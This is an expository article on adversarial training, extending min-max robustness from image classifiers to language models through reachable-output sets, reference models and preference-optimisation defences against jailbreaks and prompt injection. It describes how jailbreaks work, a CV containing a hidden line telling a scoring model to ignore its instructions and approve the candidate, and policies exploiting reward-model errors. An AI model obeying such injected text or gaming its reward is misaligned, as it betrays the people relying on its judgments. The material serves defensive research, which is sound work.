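# Robust training against adversarial outputs defined by a reference model, and why its inner maximisation is hard

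## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. It alternates between searching for inputs on which the current model fails and updating the model's parameters to improve its performance on those inputs. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers, and most of its vocabulary still comes from that work.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image that the neural network GoogLeNet had classified and raised or lowered every value in it by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change was too small for a person to see, but GoogLeNet put the altered image in a different class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls such an input an adversarial example, "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification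 or misbehavior" in a deployed model.

One explanation for adversarial examples is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Shifting each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, and an image can have many thousands. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so it is a poor substitute for an attack. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network trained on random noise misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. So it matters a great deal that training uses the worst nearby input rather than a typical one.

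### The objective

The trained model $f_\theta$ is a classifier with parameters θ. Given an image x, it returns one number per class, the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where y is the correct class. It is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

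We will later need the log-odds of one output a over another output b, which is $\log p_a - \log p_b$. For a classifier, this is the difference of the two logits, $z_a - z_b$, because the sum in the softmax cancels. It is positive when a is more probable than b under the model. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a photo of a cat the logits 3 for cat and 1 for dog. The log-odds of dog over cat is −2, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.13. If an attacker alters the photo so that the logits become 1.5 and 2.5, the log-odds rises to +1, the loss rises to about 1.31, and the classifier predicts "dog".

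Now let A(x) be the set of adversarial inputs, meaning everything an attacker may substitute for x. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \Big],$$

where L is the loss and the expectation is an average over training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard statement of the problem, though they trace its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who was writing in the 1930s and 1940s. The inner maximisation holds θ fixed and looks for the input with the highest loss, which is exactly the attacker's job. Its value is the robust loss. The outer minimisation then changes θ to bring that value down.

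The formula is appealing because it replaces a list of known attacks with a guarantee over a whole set. If the robust loss at x is small enough, no input in A(x) can fool the model. That holds only if the maximum is exact. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) points out that any actual attack gives only a lower bound on it.

For images, researchers usually take A(x) to be every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a perturbation radius ε:

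$$A(x) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The radius ε is a proxy for how much an image can change and still look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes.

### Projected gradient ascent

The set A(x) holds far too many images to try them all, so the search follows the slope of the loss. It starts from a random image inside A(x) and repeats the update

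$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{A(x)}\Big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{x^t} L\big(f_\theta(x^t), y\big) \Big).$$

The gradient records, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every pixel by α in the harmful direction. The projection $\Pi_{A(x)}$ then pulls back to the limit any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. A single step of size ε from the original image, with no repetition, is the method that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on GoogLeNet. (Most papers call the repeated version projected gradient descent, or PGD, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

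Once the search stops, the training step updates θ on the image found, as if it were an ordinary example with the original label. It is not obvious that this lowers the robust loss, because changing θ also changes which image is worst. For smooth functions and exact maximisers, Danskin's theorem shows that a small step against the gradient at the worst input does lower it. Neural networks with common activation functions are not smooth, and the search is inexact, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

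On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack of seven steps of size 2. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and 45.8% when the attack took 20 steps. The strength of the inner search also mattered, since networks trained only against the one-step attack at a large radius resisted that attack but not the repeated one. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small, bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

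### Language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the trained model, now written $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

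A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even when it is typical of the model, so the probability means little on its own. The log-odds of one response over another is more useful. As with a classifier, it is the difference between two log-probabilities, but here each is a sum over tokens.

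Two kinds of attack dominate the literature. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs, for instance by presenting a request the model would otherwise refuse as role-play. Prompt injection exploits applications that paste untrusted text into the same prompt as their own instructions. In its indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the model directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may well comply, because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

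The min-max objective carries over to both attacks, but, as Rando and colleagues explain, A(x) becomes much harder to define. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so the definition has to keep x' close enough to x for the correct label to stay the same. Otherwise, replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog and getting the answer "dog" would count as an attack. A harmful response, in contrast, should never appear, whatever the prompt, so there is no reason to require that the attacker's prompt resemble any original. Successful jailbreaks include long invented scenarios, strings of gibberish after the request, and very long inputs that dilute the model's safeguards. A list of forbidden phrases would not work as a boundary either, since there are, in David C's words, "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

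Without the bound, no agreed rule excludes prompts that produce harmful output but reveal no new weakness. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text already included in the prompt.

Prompt injection is a partial exception. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending models against it, assumes that the attacker can add text to the untrusted data but cannot change the user's instruction or the markers that separate the two. This restricts A(x) by limiting where the attacker can write, but it does not limit what they write there, so A(x) still has no radius.

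The loss also changes. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) contrasts the classifier's goal of keeping the label unchanged with "output safety", which treats prompts only as triggers for responses the model should not give. The inner maximisation raises the log-odds of a given harmful response over a refusal, and the outer minimisation lowers the same log-odds.

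### Preference optimisation and the reference model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that also compares a good response with a bad one, in this case to teach models what people like. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. DPO also uses a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally a copy of the trained model from before this stage of training and whose parameters stay fixed.

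DPO starts from an older objective. Earlier methods first fitted a reward function r(x, y) to human comparisons and then looked for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward function is reliable only for text like the text it was fitted on, and because a model trained to maximise reward without the penalty can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

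The best solution has a simple form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Rafailov and colleagues turned this round and solved for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then used a standard model of comparisons, Bradley–Terry, in which the chance that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is σ of the difference in reward, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The prompt-only term cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward function:

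$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \Big[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \Big] \right).$$

The argument of σ is β times the trained model's log-odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ minus the reference model's. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the difference is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, however good or bad the model already is. With β = 0.1, the trained model's log-odds must exceed the reference model's by 10 for the loss to fall to about 0.31. For each example, the gradient makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, and it is largest where the trained model has moved the wrong way relative to the reference. The reference model's log-odds do not depend on θ, so they affect only the size of the gradient.

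Meta-SecAlign, the defence against prompt injection that Chen and colleagues start from, uses this loss directly. A fixed template injects an instruction into the data in each training prompt. The preferred response answers the user, and the rejected response obeys the injected instruction. Training involves no inner maximisation because the template supplies the attack. Newer attacks that adapt to the defence succeed against it more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues added the inner maximisation by searching for strong injections during training. This change alone cut the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker gets the output it wants, by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks.

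The search so far runs over inputs, but the attacker wants an output, and the loss penalises that output. We can therefore state the problem over outputs instead. The candidates are the unwanted responses that inputs in A(x) can elicit from a reference model and that this model prefers to the safe answer by some margin. We then train against the candidate with the highest loss. The problem still depends on the prompts, because a response is a candidate only if some input in A(x) elicits it.

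## The set of outputs an adversary can reach

To search over outputs, we first need to know which outputs the attacker can get. For a classifier, hold the parameters θ fixed and run every adversarial input through the network. The results form the reachable set

$$Z(x) = \{\, f_\theta(x') : x' \in A(x) \,\}.$$

Each element of Z(x) is a list of logits, one per class. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, call this set the adversarial polytope when A(x) lets each pixel change by at most ε. They wanted classifiers that are provably robust. If no point in Z(x) gives a wrong class the highest logit, then no input in A(x) can fool the classifier. The outputs also have far fewer dimensions than the inputs, since a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and its list of logits has only ten.

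### Why the two searches agree

Suppose the loss depends on the input only through the output, as cross-entropy does. Then

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \;=\; \max_{z \in Z(x)} L(z, y).$$

Every x' in A(x) gives a point $z = f_\theta(x')$ in Z(x) with the same loss, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Conversely, every z in Z(x) comes from at least one x' in A(x) with the same loss, so the right side cannot exceed the left.

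The condition on the loss fails if the attacker's objective includes a penalty for odd wording, which an attacker may add because a filter would catch gibberish. Two prompts that produce the same output can then have different losses, so the output alone no longer determines the loss. The DPO loss contains the log-odds of two models, and both change when the attacker changes the prompt. The equality still holds for this loss, but only if "output" means the pair of log-odds rather than the trained model's alone.

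Searching over outputs instead of inputs moves the difficulty from the function to the set, so the problem is no easier. Over inputs, the set is a simple box, but the function is a whole neural network. Over outputs, Wong and Kolter check whether a wrong class t can beat the correct class y by minimising $z_y - z_t$. This function is linear, but the set of reachable outputs, Z(x), has a complicated shape.

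### A V-shaped reachable set

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity makes optimisation much easier. A(x) is convex for images, but Z(x) usually is not. Even a network with two hidden units can have a non-convex Z(x).

Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, u): it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the input be a single number δ between −1 and 1, and let the hidden units compute $h_1 = \max(0, \delta)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -\delta)$. The two outputs are $h_1 - h_2$, which equals δ, and $h_1 + h_2$, which equals |δ|. So

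$$Z = \{\, (\delta, |\delta|) : -1 \le \delta \le 1 \,\},$$

which is a V with its point at the origin. The input −1 gives (−1, 1) and the input 1 gives (1, 1). Their midpoint is (0, 1), and no input gives that: a first output of 0 requires δ = 0, and then the second output is 0 too.

The gap in the V does not matter if the attacker only wants one logit to beat one other. Filling in the gap gives a triangle whose three corners are all reachable, and the difference between two logits is largest at one of those corners. The gap can matter with three logits. Suppose we add a third output, −δ, and read δ, −δ and |δ| as the logits for cat, dog and fox. The attacker wants fox to beat both others, but |δ| always equals either δ or −δ, so the best available result is a tie. However, the midpoint of the outputs for δ = −1 and δ = 1 is (0, 0, 1), where fox wins by 1. Anyone who treated the reachable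 set as convex would include this midpoint and report an attack that does not exist.

Larger ReLU networks have the same structure with many more pieces. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to record which hidden units are zero for a given input. Among inputs that share a record, the network is a single linear map. Z(x) is therefore made of flat pieces joined at the edges, as the V is made of two. Listing every piece would give Z(x) exactly, but Wong and Kolter judged that exact solvers would not scale even to medium-sized networks, so they worked with a larger convex set that contains Z(x).

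### Reachable responses

The table of probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$ that a language model assigns to all possible responses is a close counterpart to the list of logits. The two-line proof holds unchanged with that table as the output. But an attacker wants a response, and it is less obvious what it means for a response to be reachable.

One definition of reachability assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt then produces exactly one response, and a response is reachable if some prompt in A(x) produces it. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, which it takes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft.

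Chatbots usually draw each token at random instead, in proportion to its probability. The softmax function never returns exactly zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every response has some chance of appearing after every prompt. On a literal reading the reachable set then contains all text, which makes it useless. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, ran into this problem and kept only the sentences whose probability reaches some threshold. If we write the threshold as ρ and let the attacker choose the prompt, the set becomes

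$$R_\rho(x) = \{\, y : \max_{x' \in A(x)} \pi(y \mid x') \ge \rho \,\}.$$

How small ρ should be depends on how many times the attacker can try. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) counts a training passage as extractable if n queries produce it at least once with a chosen probability. If a single query produces an output y with probability $p_y$, then n queries all fail with probability $(1-p_y)^n$. For $p_y$ = 0.0001, an attacker needs about 6,900 queries to have an even chance. A script can easily send that many, so a threshold of 1% would leave out responses that a patient attacker can get.

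### How much can a prompt control?

Bhargava and colleagues ran an early experiment on the size of the reachable set. They put up to ten tokens in front of short Wikipedia passages and checked whether this made a chosen target token the model's most likely next token. They searched for the added tokens automatically, with methods including greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the model's gradients to decide which prompt tokens to swap. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

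With ten control tokens, the token that actually came next in the passage was reachable over 97% of the time. For every model, the 75 tokens it already ranked most likely were reachable over 85% of the time. But 75 tokens are only about 0.1% of Falcon's 65,536-token vocabulary. When Bhargava and colleagues drew target tokens uniformly from the whole ranking, the search reached 46.43% of them for Falcon-7b.

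More surprisingly, four control tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long the control prompt had to be. A low probability under the original prompt is therefore weak evidence that a response is out of reach.

These percentages are lower bounds. A successful search proves that a token is reachable, but a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what control tokens can achieve in a single self-attention layer, the part of the model where tokens exchange information. The control tokens have to cancel any part of the layer's output that points away from the target. If that part exceeds a bound proportional to the number of control tokens, no prompt of that length can succeed. The theorem covers only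 a single layer, and the experiments cover only a single output token.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, avoid the problem of exact strings by measuring an attribute of the response, such as its length or formality. They divide the attribute's range into N bins, draw prompts at random from a distribution the experimenter chooses, and record which bins the responses fall into. They treat bins with a probability below some cutoff q as negligible, and then ask how many samples it takes to hit all the others.

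A bin with probability at least q escapes one sample with probability at most 1 − q, and escapes m samples with probability at most $(1-q)^m$. There are at most N such bins, so the chance that any of them escapes is at most $N(1-q)^m$. To keep that chance below η, it is enough to take

$$m \ge \max\left( N, \; \frac{\log(\eta/N)}{\log(1-q)} \right).$$

The first term is needed because m samples can fill at most m bins. With 100 bins and both q and η at 0.05, the bound is 149 samples. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and it is not very wasteful. In a test on formality with Gemma3-4B, the bound was 104 samples, when about 40 would have been enough.

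Cheng and colleagues then repeat the procedure from many different conversation openings. They call a value controllable if users can reach it from at least 90% of the openings, and a model fully controllable on a task if this holds for every value. By that standard, models were "seldom controllable on simple tasks". In five-turn conversations about formality, where the user reported the score after each attempt, none of three small models was fully controllable without examples in the prompt. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. But Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable on another task, which was to produce an even or an odd number. Within the Qwen family, larger models did better.

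This seems to conflict with the results of Bhargava and colleagues, whose search succeeded so often, but the two experiments differ mainly in their prompts. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests ("Generate a story that is 25% formal"), while Bhargava and colleagues optimised every token, whether or not the result made sense. The finding is also at odds with Soatto and colleagues, who argue that a skilled user can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaningful sentence, but their argument rests on a postulate about how models map meanings to meanings, which they do not test directly. An attacker also needs only one bad answer from one prompt, which is much easier than full control, where a user must be able to get every value from nearly every opening.

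Poor controllability is therefore not a sign of safety. Cheng and colleagues suggest splitting outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, when finer bins would need too many samples. With the settings above, that takes only 72 prompts, but the estimate can miss any unsafe behaviour that appears in fewer than 5% of samples. Lowering the cutoff to one in a million raises the number of samples to about 3.7 million, and even then the guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the experimenter's distribution, which is not how an attacker chooses prompts.

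### The same harmful answer in other words

Suppose a model's harmful answer has 2,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.001% under the best attack prompt. The attacker then gets a harmful answer 2% of the time. But with a threshold of 0.1%, none of these wordings belongs to $R_\rho(x)$, so the model appears safe judging by this set.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this effect in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so each gets a lower probability than the idea they share. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, encountered it in safety testing. Their least compute-intensive test computes the probability of one exact sentence of dangerous instructions, so it misses a sentence that gives the same instructions in a different order.

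The remedy is to group responses by meaning and add up their probabilities, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) proposes for multiple-choice answers. Soatto and colleagues go further and define a meaning as a class of sentences that count as equivalent. If C is such a class, then C is reachable when

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \; \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y \mid x') \ge \rho.$$

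The sum must be inside the maximum because the attacker sends one prompt at a time. If we took the maximum for each wording first, we could end up adding probabilities from different prompts. Jones and colleagues call the inner sum the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question.

This definition handles the paraphrase well, but someone or something must decide which responses belong to C. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a telltale word from the instructions, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. That check would miss instructions that avoid the word and count refusals that mention it. Another option is to measure how far a response is from a known harmful text, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026)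 does for leaked training data. This suits near-copies better than harm, since adding the word "not" can turn an instruction into a warning. The usual choice is to have a second model judge the responses. Its mistakes then carry over into the reachable set, which seems to me unavoidable for any definition based on meaning.

### A harmful answer that almost never appears

The second test case is an answer with a tiny probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without a jailbreak. They took one greedy response and then 10,000 random ones per request, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

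| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy definition of reachability corresponds to the first column, and a threshold of around 0.0001 corresponds roughly to the second. For Llama-3.1-8B, a harmful answer is reachable for about one request in sixty under the greedy definition and about three in four under the threshold.

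Rare harmful answers matter partly because models can handle many requests. If a model handles a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it gives one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk over many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit a harmful answer.

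An adversary can choose the wording, though, so an answer is negligible only if its probability is tiny under every prompt in A(x), not just the original request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an answer with probability 0.000001 under the original request may be well inside the reachable set. If an answer's maximum probability over A(x) were one in a billion, an attacker with a million attempts would have a 0.1% chance of success, and leaving it out of the set would be reasonable for most purposes.

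Sampling cannot confirm such a maximum. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an event is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n almost always contains no cases, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, but only for one prompt at a time. Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts, using 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. Of their misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten. But their queries all come from one fixed distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

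These definitions also depend on which model assigns the probabilities. If it is the model being trained, each update to θ changes the set of reachable answers.

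## What the reference model decides

We can stop the set from changing by defining it with a second model whose parameters stay fixed, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Let s be the safe answer to x, which is the correct class for a classifier and usually a refusal for a language model. The reference model's log-odds of another output y over s, under an adversarial input x', is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y, x') = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x') - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x').$$

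An output belongs to the set of adversarial outputs if some input in A(x) raises this log-odds to at least the margin τ:

$$Y_\tau(x) = \Big\{\, y \neq s : \max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y, x') \ge \tau \,\Big\}.$$

The input that achieves the maximum is the witness input for y, written $x'_y$. Training then minimises the trained model's log-odds for the worst output in the set,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{y \in Y_\tau(x)} \ell_\theta(y, x'_y) \Big],$$

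where $\ell_\theta$ is the same log-odds computed with $\pi_\theta$. If the set is empty, x adds nothing to the average.

For a classifier, y runs over the wrong classes. For a language model, letting y be any response other than s is too loose, because a refusal in different words would then count as an attack. So y should run only over unwanted responses. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, and in practice the unwanted responses are those in a dataset of harmful responses or those a judge model flags.

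Suppose s is a refusal and the attacker has just two adversarial inputs, a role-play prompt and a string of gibberish. The table gives the log-odds of three unwanted responses over the refusal.

| Unwanted response | Reference model, role-play | Reference model, gibberish | Trained model at the witness input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | −4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer told as a story | 2 | −1 | −1 |
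| Answer in French | −6 | −3 | 3 |

With τ = 0, the set includes the plain answer and the story, whose highest reference log-odds are 1 and 2, but excludes the French answer, whose highest is −3. The inner maximisation compares the trained model's values for the plain answer and the story, 0.5 and −1, and returns the plain answer. The trained model prefers the French answer much more strongly, but training never includes it.

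Using only witness inputs can hide failures too. The trained model's log-odds for the story might be 1.5 under the gibberish, but the objective includes only the story's log-odds under the role-play prompt. The objective's value is therefore a lower bound on the highest log-odds over all unwanted outputs and all adversarial inputs. However, training needs to store only one input per output.

### The closest published methods

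No paper seems to state this set explicitly, though several contain parts of it. Most work on preference training searches over inputs. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), for example, the inner problem is to find prompts that make a dispreferred response more likely.

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), the method of Hu and colleagues, comes closest. It starts from a fixed collection of harmful responses, and a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text rather than only continue it, writes prompts that could plausibly have led to each one. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they were about to train. The inner maximisation perturbs the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model to raise the loss $\ell_\theta$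 defined above. DAT differs in that it takes its responses from a dataset and requires no margin on a reference model's log-odds.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also builds its candidates from fixed text. It takes a refusal, cuts it off at several random points, and inserts the opening of a harmful response at each cut. The inner search picks the cut after which the current model most favours continuing the harmful response over returning to the refusal. As in the objective for $Y_\tau(x)$, the current model affects which candidate is worst but not which candidates are in the set.

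A reference model can also restrict an adversary through a penalty instead of a threshold. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a generator of adversarial driving trajectories to maximise a reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen reference generator. The best adversary multiplies the reference probability of each trajectory by $e^{r/T}$, where r is the reward and T is the weight of the penalty, and then normalises. It can still produce any trajectory that the reference generator can, but an unlikely one needs a higher reward. With T = 1, a trajectory that is 1,000 times less likely than another under the reference generator needs about 6.9 more reward to become equally likely. Sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so the search is still hard with a penalty.

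### Frozen and moving sets

Suppose that instead of freezing the reference model, we use the trained model as its own reference, so that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \pi_\theta$ at every step. The witness input for each output is then the trained model's worst input. Let M be the highest log-odds over all unwanted outputs and all adversarial inputs. If M is at least τ, the inner maximisation returns M, and if M is below τ, the set is empty. This is ordinary adversarial training with a cut-off. Apart from the cut-off, the new objective therefore differs from the old one only when the reference and trained models differ.

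An output leaves a moving set as soon as training pushes its log-odds below τ. Training then excludes it until a later update raises its log-odds back to τ. A frozen set keeps the output however unlikely it becomes, which guards against its log-odds rising again. A frozen set also fits the theory better, because Danskin's theorem assumes that the set being searched does not depend on θ.

The drawback is that training has no natural stopping point, because a log-odds can decrease without limit. DAT has the same problem with its fixed responses. Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds that an earlier method had used, because removing them made the model more robust. To keep the model useful, they rely on a KL penalty that holds its answers to ordinary prompts close to those it gave before training.

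Different methods use a second model to supply the bad outputs, judge them, or set the standard for good ones. $Y_\tau(x)$ mainly requires the first use, but the published results come from all three, and some of those results do not favour freezing the second model.

### Supplying the bad outputs

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. The attacker changes the image slightly so that the model describes something that is not there.

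AdPO first looks for such an image. It runs ten steps of projected gradient ascent with a radius of 2/255, pushing the image encoder's output as far as possible from the output that the original encoder gave for the clean image. It then asks the current model what each image shows. The answer for the clean image v becomes the preferred response $y_w$, and the answer for the adversarial image v' becomes the rejected response $y_l$. Both go into a version of the DPO loss,

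$$L_{\mathrm{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid v')} \right),$$

which differs from ordinary DPO in that the two responses go with different images. No one has to label anything, because the model writes both responses.

No one checks that the rejected response is wrong, either. Liu and colleagues argue that this is harmless, since two indistinguishable samples would produce no update. But that holds only if the model also processes the two images identically. If the attack fails and both answers are the same correct description, the loss still lowers the probability of that description for the adversarial image. AdPO's second loss term counteracts this by raising the probability of $y_w$ given v', with more weight on tokens to which the model already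 assigns high probability.

Liu and colleagues trained only the image encoder, attached to a language model of 450 million parameters, and then moved the encoder into the larger LLaVA-1.5-7B. They scored captions for COCO, a collection of everyday photos, by how well they agreed with human-written captions. The undefended model scored 115.5 on clean images and 4.0 under attack at a radius of 2/255. With AdPO the scores were 115.3 and 68.9, and the best earlier defence scored 57.2 under attack. In a harder test, the attacker tried to make the model output one of five chosen sentences, with 20 images for each. The attack worked on all 100 images without a defence, on between 3 and 6 with earlier defences, and on none with AdPO.

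These results are strong, but they support training against a set of rejected responses that changes with every update, because the model in training generates them. AdPO uses its frozen $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ only to anchor the DPO loss. The anchor may still matter, since a variant of DPO without a reference model did relatively poorly in the same framework.

### A second judge

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model $R_1$, which scores responses to stand in for human preferences. An adversarial output is a bad response that $R_1$ scores highly. Since people cannot check every candidate, the paper uses a second reward model $R_2$ to judge them.

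Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes such responses. Its reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold T(x) is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C makes a response below the threshold always worse for the attacker than one above it. Above the threshold, the attacker does best with a response that $R_1$ scores high and $R_2$ scores low. Bukharin and colleagues then keep only responses for which the gap between the two scores is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. They pair each with an above-average ordinary response, add around 1,000 such pairs to the training data, and train a new $R_1$ from scratch.

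So the second model in Adv-RM has the opposite role from the reference model in $Y_\tau(x)$. An output is included in $Y_\tau(x)$ because the reference model rates it highly, whereas Adv-RM selects a response because the trained model rates it highly and the second model rates it poorly.

Disagreement between the models is a better sign of a bad response when it is large. In a simulation where a third, "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for the attacker's. This supports using disagreement to find extreme cases, but not to grade ordinary ones. Disagreement also can't reveal a response that both models overrate. In the simulation, the two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors.

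On 128 test prompts in the simulation, the attack always found a response that $R_1$ scored above average and the gold model scored far below average. Attacks that swap synonyms or change the style of a text never found one. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring responses had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. After two rounds of training, the attack stopped working. Language models could then train against the hardened reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit its errors.

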